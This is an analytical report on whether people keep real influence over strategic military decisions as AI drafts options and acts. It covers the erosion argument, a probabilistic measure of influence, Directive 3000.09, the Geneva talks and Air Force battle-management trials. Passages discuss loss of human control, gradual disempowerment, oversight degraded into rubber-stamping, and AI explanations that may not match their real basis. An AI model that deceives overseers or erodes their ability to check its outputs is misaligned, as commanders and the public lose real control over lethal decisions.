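# Human control over strategic military decisions as analysis and action are automated

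## Strategic decisions, military automation and the argument that human influence declines

Military automation is the use of software and machines to do work that soldiers, analysts and staff officers used to do. For a long time this mostly meant guiding missiles, aiming guns and keeping records. In the 2020s armed forces have extended it to the analysis behind commanders' decisions by using it to sift intelligence, compare plans and recommend what to do next. People still have the right to approve or refuse, but it is unclear whether that right still lets them determine what happens. This matters most for strategic decisions, which are choices about starting, widening, limiting or ending a war, or about using nuclear weapons.

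*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) asks readers to imagine an AI adviser at a meeting of the US National Security Council, where the president and senior officials discuss defence and foreign policy. Suppose a rival's navy has begun stopping merchant ships bound for an ally, and a convoy will reach the blockade line in an hour. Overnight, software has processed the satellite images and intercepted messages and estimated what the rival intends. The president chooses the second of three responses the software has drafted, each with a forecast of losses and of the rival's next move.

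The president kept formal authority throughout, that is, the recognised right to approve or refuse an action, and could have turned down all three drafts. Human influence is something else: the degree to which the outcome would have been different had the responsible person judged differently. Suppose the president had privately thought the rival was bluffing. If that thought would have changed the order to the fleet, the president had influence. If the three drafts, the forecasts and the clock would have produced the same order anyway, the president had authority and not much more. (How anyone could test for this in practice is a hard problem of its own.)

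### Who decides what in a war

Military writers divide war into three levels. At the tactical level, junior and middle-ranking officers make decisions about single engagements, such as which vehicle to strike or when to pull a company back. They sometimes have only seconds to decide. At the operational level, a general or admiral in charge of a whole theatre combines engagements into a campaign, deciding for instance which port to take first and with what forces. At the strategic level, political leaders, advised by generals, decide what the war is for, whether to begin it, what losses and expense to accept, and when to stop. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons.

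These levels are less distinct in practice than in theory. A frigate captain who fires on a patrol boat makes a tactical choice, but it may turn out to be the first shot of a war. Escalation, a step that makes a conflict more violent or brings in more weapons, places or states, often starts far below the people who will have to answer for it. The leader's options also come from below, since theatre headquarters write most of the military plans that reach a president. Automation at lower levels could therefore alter a strategic decision even if the president's office uses none.

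### From sensor to assessment

A military decision passes through roughly six steps, and software has entered them unevenly.

Automation begins with sensor data from satellites, drones, radars and radio intercepts. The Maven Smart System, from the US company Palantir, merges such data on one digital map and marks likely military equipment and targets. *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны* ("How artificial intelligence is changing the rules of war"), an article in the Russian magazine Эксперт, ranks levels of automation from image recognition on a single drone up to this kind of "digital headquarters". At each level, according to the article, people hand over one more intellectual task, and the public hardly notices.

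The next step is analysis, which a headquarters divides among sections for intelligence, logistics, operations and so on. Each section maintains a "running estimate", a constantly updated judgement of what its part of the situation means for the commander. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, a 2026 article on automating headquarters, reports an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, because their staffs show them unrefined data. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, addresses this problem with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds.

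The third step is drafting courses of action, the worked-out plans that a staff offers a commander. In a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them counted as viable, meaning they could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. *The Machine Staff* cautions that the winning tool came from a single vendor, which had cleaned and translated the data beforehand. It adds that the exercise lasted two weeks and that one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The test is good evidence of speed on prepared problems, but much weaker evidence of how such a system would perform in a crisis in which half the reports are wrong.

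The fourth step, approval, remains with people, at least formally. The Department of War states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. That makes it decision support, which is software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The alternative is delegation, which lets a machine act without a person approving each action.

Militaries delegate to machines mainly at the fifth step, action, and have long done so. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles, can search, track, fire and check the result without help. Cyber operations may follow. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) describes a governance board inside the command that decides, task by task, which work AI agents may do unsupervised. For now, a person checks all of the agents' work. Their missions include attacking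 networks as well as defending them, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), and the command intends to widen their autonomy gradually as they prove reliable.

The last step is to assess whether the action worked and what has changed. This assessment relies largely on the same sensors as the first step. If the same software also interprets their data, a misreading that led to a strike may well lead to a wrong report of its success.

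GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI service, has reached 1.5 million users, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), out of some three million military and civilian staff. But most of the Pentagon's AI systems serve theatre commanders and the people under them. In the Department of War's strategy memorandum (2026), which the secretary signed in January, Agent Network runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which covers only the operational and tactical levels. Project Grant, also in the memorandum, does concern the strategic level. It is meant to move deterrence, or persuading a rival not to attack, from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure", but the public text gives it only a single line.

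### The decision cycle and the "loop"

Much of the discussion of speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). Orienting means interpreting the observed information using experience, training and expectations. A side that completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation, so its opponent's decisions fit circumstances that have already passed.

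Orientation is the step that deserves the most attention. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, writes that AI shortens decision times and makes orientation "increasingly machine-mediated". A person who decides after a machine has oriented chooses within the machine's interpretation. In the blockade case, the estimate that the rival was serious had largely shaped the decision before the president saw any options.

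The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's place in such a cycle. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval before acting. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervisor intervenes. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody has an opportunity to intervene. Annett adds a human "near" the loop, who shapes the framing, thresholds and intent, and she recommends moving between arrangements as tempo and the risk of escalation change. She favours the technology, which lends some weight to her remark that it can "compress opportunities for political intervention".

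Critics doubt that the middle arrangement works in real operations. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that short decision windows and automation bias turn supervision on the loop into rubber-stamping. Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer despite evidence that should have led one to reject it.

Phrases like "a human in the loop" have a further weakness when applied to strategic decisions, because they were developed for weapons, where one approval precedes one shot. A decision to widen a war depends on hundreds of earlier judgements about what the enemy is doing and what is feasible, and having a human approve the final decision doesn't specify who or what made those judgements. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, quotes Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, stating the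 official position, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." Because this statement is about responsibility, it could be true in every case even if human influence declined.

### The erosion argument

The concern that automation will erode human control over war predates today's machines. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, asked in 1960 what happens when people start a mechanical process that runs too fast for them to get the information they need to interrupt it. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, described warfare moving beyond what human senses can take in. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, reported that Chinese military academics were speculating about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat outruns human decision-making. Scharre uses "singularity"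 in the same sense in *Hyperwar*.

Most of these writers had the pace of battle in mind. The claim that people lose their hold on war and peace needs more than fast battles. As an argument it has four premises, and it will go by the name of the erosion argument:

1. Machine analysis and action come to run faster and in greater volume than people can examine.
2. People who keep formal authority then lose influence over what is decided.
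3. This reaches strategic decisions, not only single strikes.
4. Rivalry stops states from restoring human influence by slowing down or doing without the machines.

The argument works only if all four hold. Without the third, the loss of human influence is limited to the battlefield, which is a grave but different problem. Without the fourth, governments could notice the loss and reverse it.

Part of the first premise is beyond dispute. According to Ceder, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, says an agent finished in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. Whether people can examine output that quickly remains open, because checking an answer can take far less work than producing it. For example, a planner can see that a route exceeds an aircraft's fuel without having drawn up the route. If the premise is right, reviewers will spend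 less time on each item as output grows and will pass errors they would once have caught. The premise would be wrong if reviewers kept up and caught as many errors as before, perhaps by learning to check samples or using independent software to look for faults.

Two mechanisms could make the second premise true. The first is control over the options commanders see. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes military AI systems as determining which data count and how options reach commanders. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* concludes that whoever loses control over the options also loses control over the reasoning. It adds that oversight is plausible when humans have independent sources of information, but may be illusory when they have only the same information as the machine. The second mechanism is deference. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale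 and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders build intuition through practice, so relying on software erodes the judgement they would need to overrule it. It also warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and nobody notices what those models miss.

An obvious objection is that commanders have always chosen from options that other people wrote, and that human staffs also filter those options and have careers to protect. The second premise must therefore be that leaders have less influence with machine staffs than they had with human ones. If so, changing the machine's recommendation while holding the facts fixed would often change the decision, while changing the leader seldom would. A high approval rate for the machine's recommendations proves little either way, because people also follow good advisers. Leaders who reject all the options presented, ask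 for ones nobody drafted, and get outcomes that follow their own views would be better evidence against the premise.

The case for the third premise is weaker. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) reports that US strategists argue machines must take over at senior command levels because battles that once lasted days or weeks may last hours or minutes. But faster battles do not necessarily force leaders to decide faster whether to fight. Automation could more plausibly affect strategic decisions in two other ways. Software may supply the estimates that leaders deliberate over, as in the blockade case, or automated action at lower levels may escalate a clash so far that leaders have only poor choices left by the time they hear of it. If the premise is right, cabinets should receive machine-made assessments that change their decisions, and the time between a first clash and the decision to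 widen it should shrink. Evidence against it would be a war in which software handled much of the targeting while political leaders started, limited and stopped the fighting for their own reasons and at their own pace. The closest test so far is the 2026 war with Iran, in which US forces used AI heavily to prepare strikes.

The plainest evidence for the fourth premise is what officials write. The January memorandum of the Department of War calls military AI a race, concludes that "speed wins", and states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what the people responsible for it intend. The memorandum calls for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, and it puts funding under review for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. In MeriTalk's report,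 Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, similarly argues that fear must not hold the Army back, since bad actors may use the technology whatever rules the United States adopts. This is competitive pressure, the incentive to automate because a rival has done so or may do so. Scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which people lose control during a race between the United States and China, depend heavily on this pressure.

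Officials who believe they are in a race can still choose how to compete. If the premise is right, states will drop human checks they know to be valuable and cite their rivals as the reason. Evidence against it would include states keeping slow human steps where a rival had removed them, or agreeing with the rival to keep them. There are hints that states have this choice. Army Cyber Command still has people checking its agents' work, although its leaders feel the pressure as strongly as anyone. *The Machine Staff* interprets Chinese procurement documents as describing AI decision support partly as a remedy for weaknesses in China's officer corps, and it advises the United States not to copy that bet.

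### The case that leaders gain control

The opposing view is that automation increases leaders' influence, because it removes the delay and filtering that used to stand between their judgement and the outcome. Leaders had little control before, since a president in a crisis has traditionally depended on late and partial reports and on a few plans written for other contingencies. In the blockade example, if a human staff needs fifty minutes to prepare options, the president has ten minutes to think. If software needs one minute, the president has fifty-nine, which is enough to question the estimate, ask for a fourth option, have a sceptical officer criticise the preferred option, and telephone the rival.

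Several writers defend parts of the view that humans will keep their influence over strategic decisions. The American Security Project holds that a machine-enabled "decision-making stack" frees commanders for more abstract problems. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expects human decision-making, assisted by algorithms, to remain central to strategy and crisis management. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, points out that analysts had forecast the end of the human role in war before, and judges such forecasts exaggerated.

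Johnson (2022) objects on different grounds, arguing that AI cannot reliably understand a strategic environment. In a summary for CSIS, he concludes that the spread of AI makes human involvement more important along the whole chain of command. US Marine Corps doctrine, quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, likewise denies that a military decision is "merely a mathematical computation". AI systems have improved enormously since 2022, so Johnson's claim about their understanding is weaker than it was. Even if he were right about AI's limits, leaders could still lose influence, because people can defer to poor advice, especially when it is fluently expressed.

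The argument that automation saves time is harder to answer, and it depends on whether the president keeps the time saved. The president has fifty-nine minutes to decide only if the rival still takes an hour to make its next move. If the rival's staff has also automated and its ships move again after ten minutes, the president is back to nine minutes.

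## What it means for a person to control a decision

A president with nine minutes to think has the same formal authority as one with fifty-nine, because that authority comes from law and office. But a person can keep full authority over a decision while having almost no influence on it. In Britain, a bill passed by Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents, but no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708, and bills become law whether or not the monarch likes them.

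A person can also influence a decision without having the authority to make it. For example, a major on a theatre staff who cannot approve any plan might leave one off the general's slide because it looks slow. If the general would have picked that plan, the major has changed the campaign. Software that ranks or discards plans has the same kind of influence.

### A measure of influence

Take some outcome, say an attack on a port. Estimate how likely it is if the responsible person favours it, and how likely it is if the same person, facing the same facts, opposes it. Then subtract:

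influence = P(outcome | the person favours it) − P(outcome | the person opposes it)

P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given that". A result of 1 means the person's view determines the outcome, and 0 means it makes no difference. The king's influence on legislation is about 0. Suppose that in the blockade case the fleet would challenge the rival 95 times in 100 if the president favoured a challenge, and 80 times in 100 if the president preferred to wait. The president's influence is then 0.15.

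The condition "facing the same facts" is needed because presidents and their generals tend to favour attacks in the same circumstances, so a plain comparison of past crises would credit the president with influence that belonged to the generals. Without the subtraction, a person would appear to control events that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly excludes such events by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably.

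The word "favours" poses a difficulty. Suppose two officers, Reyes and Lund, each review 100 recommended strikes. Ninety-eight are sound, and two are flawed because the building marked as a command post is a clinic. Both officers approve 98 strikes, but Reyes rejects the two flawed ones, while Lund rejects two sound ones and approves the strikes on both clinics.

| Officer | Approval rate | Sound strikes approved | Flawed strikes approved | Influence |
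|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes | 98% | 98 of 98 | 0 of 2 | 1.00 − 0.00 = 1.00 |
| Lund | 98% | 96 of 98 | 2 of 2 | 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02 |

In the table, an officer "favours" a strike if the officer would want it to go ahead knowing the relevant facts. If "favours" meant only that the officer approved the strike, Lund and Reyes would both score 1, because approved strikes go ahead and rejected ones do not. That score would measure only the power to refuse. Lund did not want to bomb a clinic, yet approved the bombing of two. An officer who rejected two of the hundred recommendations at random would reject two sound ones about 96% of the time, so Lund's record is what one would expect from somebody who never looked at the recommendations. The chance of matching Reyes's record at random is 1 in 4,950. An officer who approved everything would score 0, slightly higher than Lund.

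These figures are hard to get for real decisions. Someone has to find out afterwards which recommendations were flawed, and two flawed cases are a very small sample. For strategic decisions there is almost no sample, since a president may face the choice of war once in a term. The evidence then has to come from reconstructing what each person knew and wanted, or from wargames, in which players act as leaders and make decisions in turn. Wargames allow the same crisis to be run again with a different leader.

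Whether to risk a thousand lives to reopen a strait depends on values as well as facts, and the way software words the options can tilt a leader's preference before the leader has consciously formed one. The outcome then matches the leader's wishes perfectly, even though the software helped to produce them. Measuring how closely outcomes match wishes can't detect this influence, even with more data, which is one reason to examine the conditions under which a person judges as well as the results.

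### Five conditions

Suppose a general must approve or refuse a strike on an air-defence battery in a neighbouring country that has so far stayed out of the war. Software recommends the strike because the battery's radar is tracking friendly aircraft.

The general needs relevant information, above all about whose soldiers operate the battery, since killing the neighbour's crew could bring the neighbour into the conflict. They also need enough time to get that information, but a call to the embassy takes twenty minutes and the aircraft come within range in six. They need real alternatives, such as jamming the radar or turning the aircraft back. If the display offers only "approve" and "reject", and rejecting leaves the pilots exposed, the software largely determines the decision. The general must also be competent to judge what is on the display, which includes knowing how often a rating of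 "probably hostile" is right. Finally, the general must be able to bear the consequences of refusing. If losing a pilot after refusing would end a career, while killing the wrong crew after approving would count as a software fault, most people will approve.

Meeting one condition for control very well rarely makes up for failing to meet another. For example, having a whole afternoon to decide does not help a general who cannot read the display.

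Chin and colleagues reach a similar list from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. They say a person or group in control can set and change goals, and has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also has subordinates whose goals fit its own, and "requisite variety", meaning enough possible responses to cope with whatever gets in the way. Much of what the general lacks when the display has two buttons is requisite variety. They say less about the consequences of refusing, which in a military hierarchy may matter more than anything on the screen.

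Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, define meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override system outputs", either at the point of decision or earlier, through authority over the design. The "and/or" makes this definition too broad, since Lund would meet it just by being able to allow and override outputs. But their account of how involvement changes with autonomy is useful. When software only gathers data and recommends, the person decides directly and the main danger is overconfidence. Once it ranks options and shapes courses of action, its framing begins to influence people before they deliberate. At the highest of their five levels, people exercise judgement only in design, testing and doctrine, and nobody deliberates when the machine acts. They hold that weak engagement, not autonomy alone, raises the risk. Their remedy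 includes compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation, and decision logs that others can audit.

### Hard cases

Some commanders give orders in advance and let a machine carry them out. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) traces a long history of this practice. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War calculated when to release a bomb. Later, an operator marked the target with a laser, and later still typed in coordinates. With the target-recognition software now in development, the operator defines a set of targets and an area, the "kill box". At each stage, the person decides earlier and in more general terms. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, when or where.

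A person can still control a decision through an order given in advance. In Kahn's best example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a carrier catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. The Navy's manual tells the pilot to stay "out of the loop" and watch closely. The aircraft does what the pilot would want in practically every launch, because launches are much alike and engineers have tested them exhaustively. By contrast, an order to sink anything that crosses a line at sea may fit the admiral's wishes on the first morning but violate them on the third, when refugees take to boats. An advance order preserves influence to the extent that the person foresaw the circumstances and can withdraw the order when they change. This makes advance orders poorly suited to strategic decisions, because in a crisis an intelligent opponent is working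 to create circumstances that nobody foresaw.

A minister who signs whatever the chief of staff puts forward can still influence decisions by choosing and instructing the chief of staff. This minister looks like Lund from outside, but chose the chief of staff, explained what the war was for, and will appoint someone else if the results disappoint. Had the minister wanted a shorter war, the chief of staff would have put forward different papers. In principle, a leader could influence decisions through a machine in the same way, if the leader's instructions reliably shaped what the machine produced and the leader, rather than a vendor and a procurement office, had some say in choosing and instructing it.

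A commander who could refuse recommendations but never does is harder to judge, because someone who approves all hundred may have checked each one and found it sound, or may have checked none. Finding out requires planting errors, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-ray scans of harmless luggage to see whether the screeners notice. Experiments on automation bias work in much the same way.

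Finally, a person may be able to stop a system without understanding it. Influence is always over a particular outcome, and a train passenger with an emergency brake has a lot of influence over whether the train stops but none over where it goes. This distinction matters in practice because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current US policy on AI in national security, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Someone who can only watch a system and stop it might meet that definition. But someone who doesn't understand the system will often not know when correction is needed, and few people could accept the risk of switching off a missile defence during an attack.

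### What changes when the staff is a machine

Since leaders depended on human staffs too, the erosion argument needs some respect in which a machine staff leaves them with less influence.

Scale may be the most obvious difference between software and a human staff. If a staff writes three plans overnight, the general has three to read. The labour of writing limits how much unexamined work can influence the decision, and software removes that limit.

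Shared errors are probably more serious. Suppose three headquarters each assess whether an enemy mobilisation is an exercise, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. If they all use the same model on the same data, and it errs as often as they did, all three will be wrong together one time in ten. A leader who sees three matching reports will then feel far more confident than the evidence justifies. Human staffs are not independent either, since they attend the same schools and read the same intelligence, so the real difference is less than a hundredfold. Sharing a model would still make simultaneous errors more likely, as Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear when they warn of "algorithmic monoculture".

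Accountability is less clear-cut. A staff officer writing an estimate knows that slanting it could lead to a lost promotion or a court martial, while software faces no such penalties. Kahn replies that armed forces will write rules making commanders and operators answerable for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do when ships run aground. They will no doubt write such rules, but the rules will restore human influence over decisions only if the people held responsible could have prevented the errors.

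Leaders may well be able to question software more thoroughly than they can question a human staff. A general can ask a colonel how sure she is and watch her face as she answers. A language model can explain its recommendation at any length, but the explanation may not match what produced it. Software can, however, redo a whole plan forty times in a morning, changing one assumption each time, which no human staff could do. A leader who used it this way would know more about what the advice depended on than most leaders ever have. Whether leaders do this in a crisis depends largely on how much time they have, and time pressure is central to the erosion argument.

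### Definitions of losing control

Most AI risk research on "loss of control" concerns people who can no longer constrain an AI system, according to a survey by Chin and colleagues. One definition they quote, from a 2025 paper by Somani and colleagues, describes human oversight failing to adequately constrain "an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. A cabinet could lose control of a war without any such failure, even if every program did what its makers intended.

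Chin and colleagues therefore start from what people are trying to achieve. On their account, humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and the systems involved can be far less capable than a superintelligence. They add that control depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The same change may give a general control of a campaign and cause a president to lose control of the war. Losing control of a lower-level matter, such as the choice of a single target, does not necessarily mean losing control at higher levels, so the third premise of the erosion argument needs separate evidence.

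Their survey also includes Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who describe gradual disempowerment, in which economies, cultures and states drift away from human preferences until people cannot "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This can happen without a revolt or a malfunction. Of the definitions surveyed, it is the closest to the erosion argument. Stix and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, propose grading a loss of control by its severity and duration. By that standard, a president rushed through one crisis has suffered a severe loss, but perhaps a short one if the government can rebuild its procedures afterwards. The fourth premise, about rivalry, is in effect a claim that the loss would persist.

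Influence over a war is a matter of degree, so a leader who has only a little can still lose some of it. This limits an objection that Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021), that people cannot lose control of AI that they never had. The objection has some force when applied to war, because people were starting wars they could not control long before computers existed.

### Directive 3000.09

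Governments have so far written their rules on human control to cover weapons. The main US text is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one system. Judgement here means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

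Several of the detailed requirements support the conditions for influence fairly well. Operators must be adequately trained, and the interface must be readily understandable to them. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further input. This is a sensible safeguard for orders given in advance. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before development, and a slightly different three must approve it before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need", and the law now requires notice to Congress of any waiver.

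The directive sets no minimum time for review and no standard for how many errors a reviewer must catch. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. If accepting a software recommendation counts as selecting, Lund selected 98 targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, calls the directive necessary but too limited in scope and depth for current AI.

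The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to revise the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Officials were still working on the revision in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report that relays the Washington Post. No revised text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 version still applies.

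The unpublished targeting doctrine approved in April foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and acknowledges that future war may require completely autonomous ones, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine is describing future systems and the Pentagon is describing current practice.

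The Pentagon's AI projects also don't always follow its guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, which matters because monitoring is half of what the White House means by controllability. The ten are a small sample from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

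Companies that supply the models have tried to set their own limits. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. If contracts no longer include such limits, more depends on the revised directive.

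### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts that works by consensus. Campaigners and many governments have wanted the standard to be "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, along with any that target people.

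The experts' drafts settled on a hybrid phrase. The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the campaigners' "control" with something like the American "appropriate". This compromise left the hardest question open. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the chair asked delegates whether the phrase allowed control that people exercise indirectly, before the system selects its target. Orders given in advance are control of this kind, and answering yes without further conditions would allow a great many weapons.

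The phrase's place in the draft was also contentious. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that early in 2026 the chair moved it from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, which could suggest a new duty. Turkey later stated its understanding, recorded in a United Nations transcript, that "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control.

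The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. On the last day, American and Russian delegates pressed for changes behind closed doors for about fifteen hours, according to Adevărul. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, also relaying the Washington Post, reports that they got several provisions removed, including requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably", a provision on ethics, and a requirement that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike. Of everything in the draft, the verification requirement came closest to the difference between Reyes and Lund, because verifying is more than approving. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating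 a treaty.

Governments did not go that far. The treaty's review conference, which ended early on 21 November, gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". For now, existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons as to any others: attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate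 harm and take feasible precautions.

"Meaningful human control" implies a minimum that every weapon must meet, though nobody has agreed what it is. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", lets the level vary with the task. Kahn defends it on that ground, since a rule requiring direct human involvement in everything would make carrier launches more dangerous. The American phrase is the better description of good engineering, but it is a weak limit on a government because the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. A test like the one that separates the two officers would improve either phrase. It would check whether attacks that an informed person would have refused are actually prevented.

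Both texts concern weapons that select and attack targets. The directive explicitly excludes cyber capabilities and any autonomous system that is not a weapon, and the Geneva mandate covers autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional arms (pledges about nuclear launch are separate). The software that drafted the president's three responses to the blockade is not a weapon, so neither text would govern it.

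## When machines produce options faster than people can examine them

The first premise of the erosion argument is that machines come to produce analysis and plans faster than people can, and that people then fail to keep up with examining them. The best public evidence on machines' relative speed comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The experiments provide much less evidence on whether people can keep up with examining the output.

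### The Air Force experiments

Battle managers assign aircraft and weapons to tasks during an air battle. The Air Force has divided their work into 52 choices, and each of the 2025 sprints covered one. For two weeks, in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote software for that choice while battle managers tried it and told them what was wrong.

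In DASH 2, held in July 2025, crews had to pick the best available system to destroy a target that somebody had already identified. A battle manager explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that one answer might combine weapons on two aircraft with a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them. In 45-minute simulations, the software read each order as it arrived and displayed a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. The organisers then compared crews working alone with crews using the software, according to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

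Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was therefore 400 times faster per plan. The wait for a first set of options fell by a factor of 120. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described the machines' recommendations as "sixteen-fold faster". The Air Force hasn't explained the discrepancy, and the two officers may have been timing different parts of the task. The gain was large on any of these measures, but the 400-fold figure is not reliable.

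Some of the machine plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports Claude's example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. This error is harder to notice than sending tanks on an air mission, because the reviewer has to think to check the weather. Ohlund reported that the software's error rate was about the same as the human one, but at the same rate, thirty times as many options would include thirty times as many faulty ones.

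In the DASH 3 test in September 2025, 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the human plans. American, Canadian and British operators had to plan an airstrike, reroute aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. People and software received the same briefing, which included about 20 pages of documents.

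The Air Force's full phrase was "viable and tactically valid", but it has not published a definition or a marking scheme. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund lists what the software considered: risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. A viable plan was presumably one that was acceptable on those points. The Air Force judged the plans itself. In an earlier sprint, members of Ohlund's team assessed the tools for speed, correctness, completeness and user experience, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The Air Force hasn't said whether the judges in DASH 3 knew which plans came from software.

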